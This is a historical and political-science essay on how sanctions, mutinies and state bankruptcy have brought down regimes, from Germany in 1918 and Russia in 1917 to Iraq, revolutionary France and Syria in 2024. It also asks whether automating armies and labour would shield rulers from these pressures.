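Pape finds even less evidence that sanctions can bring down governments. The 1990 list includes eleven cases in which sanctions supposedly helped destabilise a government, and he accepts none of them. He attributes nine to force, including five coups with American backing and the Tanzanian invasion that removed Idi Amin. He treats Finland in 1958 as a trade dispute. In Lesotho in the 1980s, South Africa put severe pressure on the economy while also sending in commandos, so he cannot tell which mattered more. Of the cases he does accept, Nepal comes closest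 to a regime falling under sanctions. India partly closed the border in 1989, and about a year later the king gave up power to a pro-democratic government after general strikes. Pape notes that nobody knows how much the sanctions influenced the decision to strike.

The two sides apply different tests. Hufbauer and his co-authors ask whether sanctions contributed to a result, even alongside armed force, while Pape asks whether they produced it on their own. Baldwin, a political scientist, explores a similar explanation for why governments keep using sanctions when many scholars dismiss them, which is that governments and scholars may be talking about different things. Pape's test is more useful for judging what automation would change, because applying it means identifying who removed each government. In most of the eleven cases, officers, guerrillas or a foreign army did.

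In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues extended the list to 174 cases and again found a success rate of 34%. Attempts to change a regime or make it more democratic succeeded 31% of the time, but only 23% against autocracies. Excluding Iraq as an outlier, successful attempts cost the target an average of 3.4% of its national income, compared with 2.3% for failed ones. Pape found no statistically significant link between economic loss and success in his corrected version of the earlier list.

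The link is weak partly because rulers can choose who suffers. When Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell while white people's standard of living rose. Pape argues that an autocrat can likewise give his supporters and security forces a larger share of a shrinking economy. The people least able to remove him then suffer most.

### Which autocrats are most exposed

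*Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, examines sanctions against authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997. It uses survival models and corrects for the fact that governments do not choose targets at random. Sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose office, both by regular means and through coups, but had little effect on the leaders of single-party and military regimes.

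Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference to how each kind of regime raises and spends money. Personalist rulers buy loyalty with patronage and often depend on foreign aid and trade to pay for it. Party and military regimes can usually raise more tax at home and shift spending towards rewards for supporters or repression. In their 2015 book, *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival*, Escribà-Folch and Wright identify personalist rulers without large oil revenues as the most vulnerable.

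Personalist rulers often survive lost wars because no committee can vote them out. The pattern under sanctions is nearly the reverse, because subordinates can stop working for a ruler who stops paying them without needing a committee to act.

Autocracies are prime targets of outside pressure (von Soest, *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, 2023), and recent studies help explain how they withstand it. In *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema found that Western sanctions after 2014 hurt the Russian companies they targeted, but that companies the government considered strategic did better than the others, apparently because the state protected them. In *To Russia with Love?* (2023), Robert Gold, Julian Hinz and Michele Valsecchi compared Russian districts and found that support for Vladimir Putin and his party rose where the same sanctions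 caused larger trade losses. In the average district, the sanctions raised their vote share by about 13%. Russian elections are neither free nor fair, but fraud would distort this comparison only if it had increased more in the districts that lost more trade.

Researchers disagree about whether sanctions increase repression. Dursun Peksen found in 2009 that governments under sanctions killed, tortured and imprisoned more of their opponents. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier argued in *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (2020) that the United States tends to impose sanctions on governments whose human rights records are already poor. After accounting for this, they found no harmful effect on basic human rights.

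### The blockade of Germany, 1914–1919

Britain and France began cutting off German overseas trade in August 1914 and extended the ban to all goods in March 1915. Germany could still buy through its neutral neighbours, and in the first half of 1916 food worth five million marks arrived from the Netherlands every day. Allied pressure on neutral countries and American entry into the war gradually closed that route. By 1918 German imports had fallen to a fifth of their pre-war volume, according to Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020). He cites estimates that between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition.

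Davis (2014), in *Food and Nutrition (Germany)*, describes how the shortage turned into political unrest. People queued for hours for goods that often ran out, and the police struggled to control the disputes that followed. The government responded with rationing and price limits. These measures convinced the public that the state owed them food, but the state could not supply it. Soldiers resented their officers' better rations and complained that the authorities had let their families go hungry while they were at the front.

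Workers in war industries had more leverage than most hungry civilians. In April 1917 nearly 200,000 metal and munitions workers in Berlin went on strike, mostly over food, according to *The British Blockade During World War I*, a student journal article. In January 1918 another strike in the city grew from 100,000 to 400,000 people within days, according to *This Day In History*. This time the strikers demanded an end to the war. The army put large factories under military control and drafted many strikers.

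Food was also a grievance in the navy. On 3 August 1917, sailors on the battleship *Prinzregent Luitpold* refused to put to sea until their officers dealt with complaints about food and other matters. According to a British record in The National Archives, poor rations and the officers' attitude were the main causes of that year's unrest. The record's informant, a seaman from Lorraine, may have exaggerated the discontent because he sympathised with France, but his account fits what Davis reports about soldiers.

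Historians disagree about how much of Germany's hunger the blockade caused. Estimates of how much of its food Germany imported before the war range from a tenth to a third or more. Kramer argues that the war's effects inside the country probably mattered more. Two-thirds of the men in farming joined the army, which also took horses, and the area planted with potatoes fell by 31%. Farmers who disliked the official prices hoarded food or sold it illegally. Germany had also gone to war with Russia, which had supplied about a quarter of its imported wheat. Kramer concludes that the blockade and the wider economic war caused at most half of the shortage that came from abroad.

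Cox gives the blockade more of the blame. She analysed the heights and weights of nearly 600,000 German schoolchildren, measured between 1914 and 1924, and attributes the severe malnutrition she found to the blockade. The measurements are strong evidence that children were hungry but weaker evidence of the cause, since a child would be equally thin whether the blockade intercepted the grain or farmers kept it.

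Germany sought an armistice in 1918 because its army had lost on the battlefield and was running short of fuel, lubricants and rubber, not because its people were hungry. In mid-October one of the army's commanders, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, warned that German aircraft might be grounded within two months. Food was scarce that year but less so than in the winter of 1916–17, and Kramer finds that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision. Pape therefore counts the blockade as a success in economic warfare but a failure as a sanction. Harrison (2019) explains in *Was the Food Weapon a Myth?* that the German generals benefited from the idea that hunger had decided the war, because it supported their story that civilians had betrayed an unbeaten army.

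The German emperor fell in November 1918 after a naval mutiny spread to soldiers and workers. Davis argues that the government's failure to feed people contributed greatly to that unrest. Hunger may have had little effect on the military defeat but a large effect on whether the regime survived it. The blockade continued until July 1919, and Howard finds that it prolonged malnutrition under the new republic.

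If Germany's army had consisted of machines, the farms would have kept their workers, and the same blockade would probably have caused less hunger. The machines would also have had no families at home to worry about. But Rupprecht's fuel problem would have been at least as serious.

### Sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Saddam Hussein's troops invaded Kuwait. In December, Hufbauer and Schott told the US Congress that sanctions would probably force him to withdraw, though it might take a year or two. An American-led coalition drove his army out two months later. The sanctions stayed in place until May 2003. In 1997, Pape called them the most extreme in history and estimated that they had deprived Iraq of 48% of its national income for over five years.

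The Iraqi government began rationing food within weeks of the ban. Each household registered with a local agent, usually a shopkeeper, who supplied flour, rice, sugar, cooking oil and tea at a nominal price. Inflation then destroyed the value of salaries, and many families who had bought their food in the market came to depend on the ration. In 1996 the government agreed to a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine. The ration roughly doubled, to more than 2,000 calories a day, and by 2003 it was the main source of food for about 60% of Iraqis.

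Sanctions meant to turn Iraqis against the government made them more dependent on it. Rationing also gave officials a register of nearly every household and a new way to punish people. The US State Department reported that officials threatened to withhold ration cards from families who kept their sons out of paramilitary training. An Iraqi who joined a revolt therefore risked his family's food as well as his own life.

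Some insiders did turn on Saddam. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, and the security services broke up a CIA-backed coup plot in 1996. But Saddam still had money for the people he relied on most. An inquiry led by the American economist Paul Volcker found that his government earned about $11 billion by smuggling oil and $1.8 billion from bribes and illegal surcharges within the UN programme.

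Saddam could also use his people's suffering against the sanctions. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and his government indicated that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country. In a 2017 article, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared it with later surveys, found no such rise, and concluded that the government had manipulated the figures. Iraqis had become much poorer, but the death tolls that critics of the sanctions often quoted were probably far too high.

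The embargo was more effective at denying Iraq military supplies. In *Containing Iraq* (2004), George Lopez and David Cortright argue that it stopped Saddam from rebuilding his army and weapons programmes after 1991. They cite estimates that military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to an average of less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. The army was short of modern equipment and spare parts when Iraq was invaded in 2003. The embargo therefore probably helped to end the regime by making conquest easier, although desertion and Saddam's precautions against a coup also weakened the defence.

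### Economic pressure on an automated regime

Hunger and unemployment would put much less pressure on a regime that needed little from its citizens. The strikes in Berlin alarmed the German government because the army needed the strikers' shells. Saddam had reason to feed Iraqis because he needed soldiers, clerks and public order. A ruler whose machines did the work and the policing might have no such reason, and sanctions that impoverished the population could then kill many people without weakening him.

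He would also have fewer people to pay. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year and spends $7 billion of it on soldiers, police, officials and allies, and $1 billion on imported parts. If sanctions halve his income, he cannot meet his payroll, and some of the people he fails to pay are armed. Now suppose he replaces most of them with machines, so that he spends $1 billion on pay and $3 billion on imported parts. The same loss of income leaves him with $1 billion to spare. But if every foreign supplier refuses to sell him parts, his forces shrink as the machines wear out, however much money he has. Automation would thus protect a personalist ruler from the loss of revenue that has made such rulers vulnerable to sanctions, but make him more vulnerable to an embargo on parts.

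The nearest real comparison is an oil-rich autocracy, where a small workforce produces much of the state's income. Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Aramco, employs about 75,000 people in a country of roughly 35 million. Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that growing oil wealth helps autocracies last, mainly by making a rival group less likely to overthrow them and set up another dictatorship. It also raises military spending, which may deter coups. Oil exporters are also hard for a single country to punish. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that oil trades on a world market, so another buyer can usually take what one country refuses.

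Oil-rich rulers still depend on people in ways that a fully automated regime would not. Their oil money pays for soldiers, officials and subsidies, and they can lose support when that income falls. Their oil workers can also strike, as Iran's did in 1978, shortly before the shah fell. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, survived a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003 by dismissing about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce, but he had to find other people to run the wells.

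The comparison with oil-rich autocracies is also misleading about trade. An oil exporter sells a common product to many possible buyers, whereas an automated regime might have to buy specialised parts from a few suppliers. The United States already restricts sales of one such part, the most advanced computer chips. The comparison may therefore overstate an automated regime's vulnerability to its own people and understate its vulnerability to an embargo.

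An embargo works only as long as the target needs imports. Before 1914, Germany relied on saltpetre from Chile to make explosives. By the end of 1915, German factories were making 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives, partly by extracting it from the air. Germany had no comparable substitute for oil, 90% of which it had imported. Stockpiles can also last longer than expected. Pre-war calculations put the Ruhr's industrial stocks of materials such as rubber and non-ferrous metals at about three months' supply. After four years of war, according to Kramer, Germany still had enough non-ferrous metals to make munitions for at least another year.

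## Case histories of mutiny: Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918

Russia's tsar in early 1917 and Germany's kaiser in November 1918 both lost power after armed men stopped obeying orders in the middle of a war. Germany could still make munitions at the time, and Russia's army was better supplied than it had been two years before. Historians can use telegrams, diaries and later inquiries to trace, almost hour by hour, who refused which order.

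### Petrograd, 23 February to 3 March 1917

Tsar Nicholas II took command of the army in August 1915, after it lost Poland, and so became personally identified with the war. By the end of 1916 prices were rising fast in the capital, Petrograd (now St Petersburg), and food was short. Taylor's *The Army and the Revolution, 1917* describes politicians looking for officers who would join a palace coup. One of them, Aleksandr Guchkov, later wrote that he had failed to involve anyone from the military. Part of the elite had already abandoned the tsar, but it could not remove him without soldiers.

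On 23 February (8 March in the modern calendar, which was thirteen days ahead of Russia's), women from the textile mills went on strike and marched for bread, and metalworkers joined them. By 25 February the strike was general. The city had only about 3,500 police, so the authorities turned to the garrison of 180,000 soldiers, who were reluctant to clear the streets. That evening the tsar, at army headquarters in Mogilev, hundreds of kilometres away, demanded complete order in the capital by the next day.

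On Sunday 26 February the troops obeyed orders to fire on the crowds. Around 100 people died, and the government seemed to have won. But overnight, some soldiers of the Volynsky regiment who had fired decided not to do it again. On Monday morning they mutinied and their officers fled. A sergeant, Timofey Kirpichnikov, helped lead them to the neighbouring barracks, where they called on other regiments to join. More than 65,000 soldiers had mutinied by that evening, and over 170,000 by 1 March.

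This refusal decided the outcome in the capital, because the crowd was not obviously stronger on Monday than on Sunday, when it lost. But the crowd was also necessary, since without it the soldiers would have had no order to refuse.

Nicholas could still try to retake the city with troops from the front. On 27 February he put General Nikolai Ivanov in charge of a relief force of several divisions. His chief of staff, General Mikhail Alekseev, hurried to assemble it and told a subordinate headquarters that "our future depends on it". Ivanov reached Tsarskoe Selo, a royal residence outside Petrograd, at nine in the evening on 1 March, ahead of his reinforcements. Three hours later the tsar telegraphed him to halt, and the force never attacked. Soviet historians blamed this on unreliable troops. Hasegawa, in *The February Revolution, Petrograd, 1917*, traced the units' movements and concluded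 instead that the high command had changed its policy.

Alekseev had changed his mind during the night of 28 February. Reports from Petrograd suggested that politicians from the Duma, the Russian parliament, were restoring order. One of them, Aleksandr Bublikov, had seized the transport ministry and telegraphed every railway station to say that the Duma was in power and that workers should keep the trains moving. Alekseev told Ivanov that negotiation might now avoid a civil war. Taylor points out that Alekseev had very little reliable information to support this, and suggests that he filled the gaps with what he hoped was true.

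The railways also affected the outcome in another way. Nicholas had set out by train for Tsarskoe Selo, but after reports that revolutionaries held stations ahead, the train went instead to Pskov, where General Nikolai Ruzsky had his headquarters. On the evening of 1 March Ruzsky persuaded him to accept a government answerable to the Duma. By the next morning, the Duma's chairman, Mikhail Rodzyanko, was saying that only abdication would be enough.

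Alekseev then telegraphed the commanders of the other fronts that he saw no alternative to abdication, and asked them to tell the tsar if they agreed. They all did, although one also cursed the Duma. The new government controlled the railways that fed the armies, and the generals feared that a fight for Petrograd would spread the mutiny to the front and lose the war. Nicholas abdicated that day in favour of his brother Mikhail, who refused the throne on 3 March.

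Historians disagree about how hard the generals pushed the tsar. Matitiahu Mayzel wrote that the high command wanted to be rid of him. George Katkov and Allan Wildman thought that Alekseev came close to insubordination when he told Ivanov to hold back. Taylor disagrees with all three, because Alekseev and Ruzsky never suggested that they would disobey if Nicholas decided to fight. Hasegawa seems to have changed his view of the politicians. His 1981 edition treated their actions, like those of the generals, as reactions to the crisis, while the revised edition describes a liberal conspiracy to force the tsar out. In all of these accounts, the generals were still sending troops against the revolution on 28 February and had stopped two days later, after the garrison had joined it.

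### Germany, 29 September to 10 November 1918

In Germany the army's leaders gave up first. On 29 September 1918 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff told Kaiser Wilhelm II that Germany needed an armistice at once. A new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, asked US President Woodrow Wilson for terms in early October. Soldiers and sailors could now see that the war was lost, and they had little reason to die in its last weeks. On 23 October Wilson made it fairly plain that he wanted the monarchy gone.

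Ludendorff resigned three days later and General Wilhelm Groener replaced him. Groener reached army headquarters at Spa, in Belgium, on 30 October. The Kaiser arrived the same day. Terraine writes in *The War Must Be Ended, Part II* that he came because he could no longer bear the calls in Berlin for his abdication.

The naval command had meanwhile planned a last battle against the British fleet without telling the government. On 29 October it ordered the ships at Wilhelmshaven to prepare, but some crews refused, believing the admirals were sending them on a "death voyage". The admirals cancelled the operation, arrested hundreds of men and sent part of the fleet to Kiel. On 3 November a patrol there fired on a crowd demanding the prisoners' release and killed at least seven people. By the next evening the mutineers controlled the city.

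Sailors then commandeered trains and carried the revolt from town to town. The troops stationed inside Germany, known as the Home Army, were supposed to stop them but usually welcomed them as comrades. The Home Army's refusal turned a naval mutiny that had prevented a battle into a revolution. Within days, elected councils of workers and soldiers had replaced the old authorities in much of northern Germany and the Ruhr.

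Wilhelm still trusted the men at the front. He had visited soldiers from fourteen divisions on 4 November and thought they received him well. On 8 November he announced that he would lead them home against the revolution. His generals had already chosen three tired divisions for the purpose. The first was in no condition to go. The second mutinied while assembling to secure the Rhine bridges, and its men put on red armbands and sold or gave away their weapons. The third, the 2nd Guards, had an excellent record but only about 1,200 infantry left. It sent its vets, engineers and supply staff ahead to a base near Berlin, where mutineers disarmed them as they got off the train.

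On the evening of 8 November, Groener and his staff decided the march was impossible. Revolutionaries held the Rhine bridges, the army's supply chief estimated he had food for eight days, and Berlin was 600 kilometres away through hostile territory. The army could not pull more divisions out of the line until the Allies stopped attacking. These were practical problems, although some existed only because the Home Army had let the revolution spread.

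Groener also wanted to know whether the men would march at all. He suspected senior headquarters of hiding bad news, so he and his staff summoned fifty commanders of regiments, brigades and divisions to Spa. Thirty-nine arrived in time to give their opinions on 9 November. Only one thought the Kaiser could lead the troops to retake Germany, while fifteen were doubtful and twenty-three said no. Eight ruled out the men fighting Bolshevism at home, twelve thought they would first need a long period of rest and training, and nineteen were doubtful.

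While the officers were still answering, Groener told Wilhelm that the army would march home in good order under its generals, but not under him.

Monarchists later complained that the poll was unfair. The officers had travelled through the night without food, and Hindenburg had just told them the situation was almost hopeless. General Friedrich von der Schulenburg, who also advised the Kaiser that day, argued that the army could find enough loyal units in eight to ten days. Headquarters also acted on some doubtful reports. It heard that the 2nd Guards were "totally unreliable", but their commander afterwards insisted that he had them firmly under control. Groener may have underestimated how many men would obey, but the regime did not have the eight to ten days that Schulenburg's plan required.

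Berlin fell that day. Its garrison had almost 60,000 men, but the commanders relied mainly on three battalions of experienced light infantry, probably fewer than 3,000 men. On the morning of 9 November thousands of workers marched towards the centre with signs asking the soldiers not to shoot. The war minister ordered the light infantry guarding his ministry not to fire, and they broke their rifles and machine guns instead of letting the crowd take them. Other units gave up when they heard about this. Fifteen people died in the city that day.

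*Wilhelm II (Fourth from Left) Crosses the Dutch Border*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how Prince Max, facing an ultimatum from the Social Democratic leader Friedrich Ebert, announced the Kaiser's abdication without his agreement. Wilhelm was told that even the elite battalion guarding him might not be reliable, and he left for the Netherlands before dawn on 10 November.

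Historians still dispute how far the German army at the front had stopped obeying. Wilhelm Deist argued in 1992 that soldiers had spent the last months of the war on a "covert strike", avoiding combat in huge numbers without openly mutinying. Hundreds of thousands of men were loitering around stations and supply dumps behind the lines, which fits his argument. But more than a million were still holding the front in November, and Allied reports describe stubborn resistance. Anne Lipp objects that a strike needs leaders and a common aim, whereas most German deserters acted alone. Alexander Watson puts more weight on exhaustion and argues that junior officers often led their men into captivity.

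If Deist is right, the army had begun to withdraw its cooperation well before the fleet mutinied. His critics' evidence suggests that many soldiers were willing to fight the Allies until the armistice but not to fight other Germans for the Kaiser. A ruler who relies on the same soldiers to fight wars and to suppress revolts may find out only during a revolt that they won't suppress it.

### Crowds, mutineers and generals

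The channels operated in a different order in the two countries. In Petrograd the mass revolt came first, the garrison mutinied on the fifth day, and the generals abandoned the tsar last. In Germany the high command admitted defeat a month before the sailors mutinied, and the largest crowds came out after many garrisons had already stopped resisting. But in both countries, the generals told the ruler to go only after troops at home had refused to put down the revolt.

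The mutinies also help to explain why the regimes fell along with their rulers. Alekseev and the leading Duma politicians hoped to save the dynasty by replacing Nicholas with his young son, under a regent. Nicholas prevented this by abdicating for the boy as well, and Rodzyanko then told Alekseev that Mikhail had no popular support. By then a council of workers and soldiers was meeting in Petrograd, and almost the entire garrison had sided with the revolution. In Germany, Ebert suggested to Groener on 6 November that the monarchy might survive if a relative replaced Wilhelm. Groener refused, and three days later another Social Democrat proclaimed a republic to a crowd in Berlin. In both countries, elites might have removed the ruler and kept the regime if the mutineers had given them time.

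It is less certain that the generals' advice was needed. If Alekseev had told Ivanov to press on, Ivanov would have had to take a large city from 170,000 mutineers, and his own men might have joined them. Berlin was already in the revolutionaries' hands when Wilhelm accepted that he had to go.

### The claim that revolts cannot beat a loyal army

Both collapses fit the theory in Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943). *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), a review in The Spectator, summarised her argument that what the armed forces do, which depends on their political position, generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. Chorley examined many historical examples, with separate chapters on defeat in war, soldiers' grievances and fraternisation between soldiers and crowds. All three were present in 1917 or 1918. But she wrote after both revolutions, so they cannot independently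 test her theory.

Russell (1974), in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force*, designed a better test by including failed rebellions. She compared seven successes, such as Mexico in 1911, Bolivia in 1952 and Cuba in 1959, with seven failures, such as Honduras in 1933 and Austria and Spain in 1934. Her sample included neither Russia in 1917 nor Germany in 1918. According to a summary in Tófalvi (2013), *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, she found that governments defeated rebellions only when their army and police held together and the government used them effectively.

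Fourteen cases is a small sample, and soldiers' loyalty depends partly on who is winning. In China, many government units changed sides in 1948 and 1949, after the Communists had destroyed other armies in the field. A researcher who finds disloyal troops in every successful rebellion may therefore be counting some soldiers who deserted because the rebellion was succeeding. In Petrograd, however, the Volynsky regiment mutinied the morning after the government had apparently won, which is hard to explain as joining the winning side. That explanation is more plausible for the regiments that followed it later that week.

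Tófalvi mainly objects that Russell did not explain what makes an army loyal. Her statistical study of movements for regime change between 1990 and 2012 supports the view that armies are less likely to turn on a ruler if he pays them well, favours them over rival forces and recruits them in ways that keep them distant from society. By this reasoning, conscripts like those who filled the Petrograd garrison are a risk because they serve briefly and have friends and relatives in the crowd.

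Later research mostly supports the emphasis on armies. Barany (2013), in *Armies and Revolutions*, agrees that a revolution's success depends largely on how the regular army responds, and thinks that an observer who knows enough about the army and its society can often guess the response. *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* finds that revolts fell sharply in the early twentieth century in countries that strengthened and professionalised their armed forces, although some kinds of revolt continued. This finding concerns the strength of armies more than their loyalty, but it suggests that people are less likely to rebel when they expect to lose.

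Mutinies do not always bring down regimes, and looking only at two collapses makes them seem more dangerous than they are. In *Mutiny amid Repression*, Bushnell (1985) counted 211 mutinies in the Russian army between 17 October and 31 December 1905, counting only incidents in which at least eight soldiers collectively resisted orders. Nicholas II still kept his throne for another eleven years. The German navy contained the unrest of August 1917 and executed two sailors for it. Austro-Hungarian sailors who mutinied at Cattaro, on the Adriatic, in February 1918 gave up after three days because loyal troops had arrived.

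Nobody knows how often mutinies end this way. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, point out that mutinies have received little empirical study compared with coups. The Russian and German cases can show who refused, in what order, and what each refusal made impossible. Because neither ruler had a loyal garrison, the cases cannot show that one would have saved him.

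### The same crises with machines in the garrison and the fleet

Suppose machines had replaced the Petrograd garrison's soldiers in Russia, and the fleet's crews and the Home Army's troops in Germany. Suppose also that the machines obeyed the existing commanders and everyone else was still human. The table goes through each step of the two collapses under those assumptions.

| Step | With machines in the garrison and the fleet |
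|---|---|
| **Russia:** workers strike and march for bread | Remains, at least until the shooting starts |
| The garrison mutinies | Disappears |
| The Duma's politicians take over the railways | Much harder, because the government still holds the capital |
| Generals advise the tsar to abdicate | Possible, but they have less reason to |
| **Germany:** the high command admits defeat | Remains |
| Crews refuse to sail | Disappears, so the fleet goes out to fight |
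| The Home Army lets the revolution spread | Disappears |
| Front-line commanders doubt that their men will march | Remains, because the field army is still human |
| Ministers and the Allies press the Kaiser to go | Remains |

Nicholas would probably have survived February if machines had policed the capital. Machines that fired on Sunday would have kept firing on Monday, and Alekseev carried out the tsar's orders until he learned that the capital was lost. But the machines could not have baked bread or made shells, and a long strike in Petrograd's factories would have hurt the army. Millions of human soldiers were also still at the front. Fewer than one in ten of their officers had served before the war, and in January 1917 the secret police had warned that only these prewar officers could be expected to stay loyal during mass protests. The tsar might have faced a mutiny at the front a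 few months later.

Nicholas would also have had the same generals. Alekseev, Ruzsky and Aleksei Brusilov were already urging him to make political concessions while they sent troops against the revolution. Whether machines would have strengthened him against these generals depends on who controlled the machines. If an automated garrison had answered to Alekseev, he could have insisted on concessions much more forcefully than he did in 1917.

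If machines had crewed the German fleet, it would have sailed. The British fleet was larger and would probably have won, and the attack might have wrecked the armistice talks. By refusing to sail, the human crews saved the Kaiser's government from another blunder.

At home, machines would have stopped the trains carrying the rebellious sailors, or replaced the sailors altogether. The result in Berlin is harder to predict, because the light infantry at the war ministry had an order not to shoot. Machines would have obeyed that order too, and automation would not have made a minister willing to order them to fire.

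Even a ruthless minister could not have won the war for Wilhelm. Germany's allies had collapsed, the enemy was advancing, and Prince Max's government wanted better terms than Wilson seemed willing to give the Kaiser. Wilhelm's own ministers might well have removed him, and they could then have given the throne to a relative. With no mutineers in the streets, the monarchy might have outlasted him. Automation would probably have helped the tsar in February 1917 more than the Kaiser in November 1918, because the immediate threat to Nicholas came from inside the country, while Wilhelm was also losing to foreign armies.

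If the German field army had been automated as well, Groener would not have needed his poll. He would still have needed fuel for the journey and control of the Rhine bridges, which rebels might have reached first. Every division he sent to Berlin, whether of men or machines, would also have left a gap in the front for the Allies to advance through.

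## Case histories of bankruptcy and unpaid forces

The soldiers and sailors who mutinied in 1917 and 1918 wanted the war to end. Soldiers may also abandon a ruler because their pay no longer feeds their families, and an army can then dissolve without an organised mutiny.

The process usually begins with a fall in revenue or a rise in debt, often because of a war. Most governments then pay their soldiers late, or print money and pay them on time in a currency that buys less each month, rather than openly cut their wages. Soldiers and officials take second jobs, demand bribes, sell the government's fuel and rations, or go home. Many of those who leave stay on the payroll because an officer is collecting their wages, so the ruler may not know how many men he has left. When a challenger appears, too few soldiers are at their posts to stop him, and those who are there have little reason to try.

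A bankrupt ruler can also lose power while his soldiers are still on duty. To raise new taxes or loans, he needs the agreement of people with money, and he may have to summon them and bargain. They can demand a share of power in return, and he cannot easily send them home because he still needs the money.

### France, 1786 to 1789

France went bankrupt after winning a war. From 1778 it fought Britain on the side of the American rebels, mostly with borrowed money, and by the end of the war the monarchy owed about 3.4 billion livres. Its finance minister, Jacques Necker, had published accounts in 1781 that showed a surplus by leaving out the cost of the war, so later ministers had trouble convincing anyone that they needed new taxes.

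Charles-Alexandre de Calonne, France's finance minister, told King Louis XVI in 1786 that the state was close to bankruptcy. The government expected a deficit of 112 million livres that year, and its war loans would start to fall due the following year, according to the Mises Institute, an American group that promotes free markets. Interest took half of the annual budget, the armed forces a quarter and the royal court 6%, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Breakdown of the Old Order*.

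The government could not have closed its deficit by cutting spending. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, gives estimates for 1788 of 629 million livres in spending and 503 million in revenue. If half of that spending was interest, creditors were due about 315 million livres, or 63% of revenue. Closing the gap through the armed forces alone would have meant cutting their funding by about four-fifths. Earlier kings had refused to repay some of their debts, but Louis thought that dishonourable.

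Calonne proposed a tax on all land, including land owned by nobles. New taxes had to go through the parlements, high courts whose mostly noble judges were likely to object. He could have asked the king to call the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, but it had not met since 1614 and nobody could predict what it would do. According to the World History Encyclopedia, he thought it would be safer to call an Assembly of Notables, whose members the king chose himself.

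The notables met in February 1787 but did not approve the tax, and Louis dismissed Calonne in April. The parlement of Paris then argued that only the Estates-General could consent to new taxes. Louis exiled its judges to a provincial town, but recalled them within weeks and dropped the land tax. That September, Prussian troops invaded the Dutch Republic to crush a movement that France had supported, and the French government could not afford to intervene. In July 1788 the government agreed to call the Estates-General, and in August it suspended some payments to its creditors.

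The Estates-General opened in May 1789. On 17 June the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly and ruled existing taxes illegal, but allowed people to go on paying them as long as the assembly sat. If the king had dissolved it, taxpayers would have had an excuse to stop. The deputies also promised to honour the king's debt, which gave his creditors a reason to support the assembly.

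Louis brought troops towards Paris in early July. Many men of the Paris-based French Guards sided with the crowds, and some helped to capture the Bastille fortress on 14 July. Commanders doubted the loyalty of their other units and withdrew them. Disobedient soldiers therefore finished off the absolute monarchy, but only after the king had tried and failed for nearly three years to get money from his elites. *Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution* (Sargent and Velde, 1995) traces how the financial problem, which outlasted him, pushed the revolutionaries into monetary experiments that ended in hyperinflation.

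The crisis fits Skocpol's theory, since competition with Britain had driven the monarchy into a quarrel with its landowners. The sociologist Jack Goldstone agrees that conflict between the state and its elites was essential, but does not share her assumption that peasants always had enough grievances to revolt. Goldstone explains in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017) that he thought ordinary people's living standards had risen and fallen over the centuries, and that revolts were more likely when they fell.

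In Goldstone's theory, population growth makes prices rise faster than traditional taxes, so the government runs short of money. It also leaves more members of rich families competing for a limited number of posts, while wages fall and young people crowd into the cities. He first built an index for England that combined measures of state debt, elite competition and the potential for mass protest. He reports that its peak also matches the timing of the French Revolution. Population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion from 1500 to 1900 that he studied.

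Most historians rejected Goldstone's theory when he published it as a book in 1991. Britain's population also grew quickly in the late eighteenth century without a revolution, so population growth alone cannot have been enough to cause one. But both theories imply that France's debt was dangerous because the people whose money the king needed could refuse him.

### Syria, November and December 2024

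Syria's army dissolved in twelve days. President Bashar al-Assad had answered protests in 2011 with force, which led to a long civil war and ruined the economy. Exports fell from $18.4 billion in 2010 to $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Bank figures in the Daily Sabah. Foreign sanctions added to the damage. The government covered much of its deficit by printing money. As a result, planned spending for 2024 more than doubled in Syrian pounds but fell by 44% in dollars, to $3.1 billion, according to Al Majalla's *Syria’s draft national budget for 2024*.

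Soldiers' pay lost its value in the same way. Decrees roughly doubled military salaries in 2021, but inflation passed 100% that year and the pound kept falling. In Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024), Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, says he earned 500,000 pounds a month, worth about $40, and sometimes spent all of it on food because the army's rations were looted before they arrived. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad’s Army* describes soldiers whose last salary was barely more than $20.

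Soldiers who could earn more elsewhere, or whose families could pay, paid their officers to let them stay at home. By early 2023 a soldier typically let his officer keep his whole salary and added another 500,000 pounds a month, twice the previous year's fee, according to Enab Baladi's *Army soldiers pay to evade service* (2023). The state was therefore paying wages for empty posts. Khouli's outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib should have had nine soldiers but had three, one of whom his superiors did not trust with a gun. Even a brigade of the Republican Guard, an elite force, had shrunk from about a thousand men to less than half that by September 2024.

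Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group based around Idlib, attacked on 27 November. When Khouli's commander called and told him to stand and fight, Khouli switched his phone to airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes and walked away. "I looked back and saw everyone walking behind me," he told Reuters. Each man who left made it easier for the next to leave, much as in Granovetter's model of a riot.

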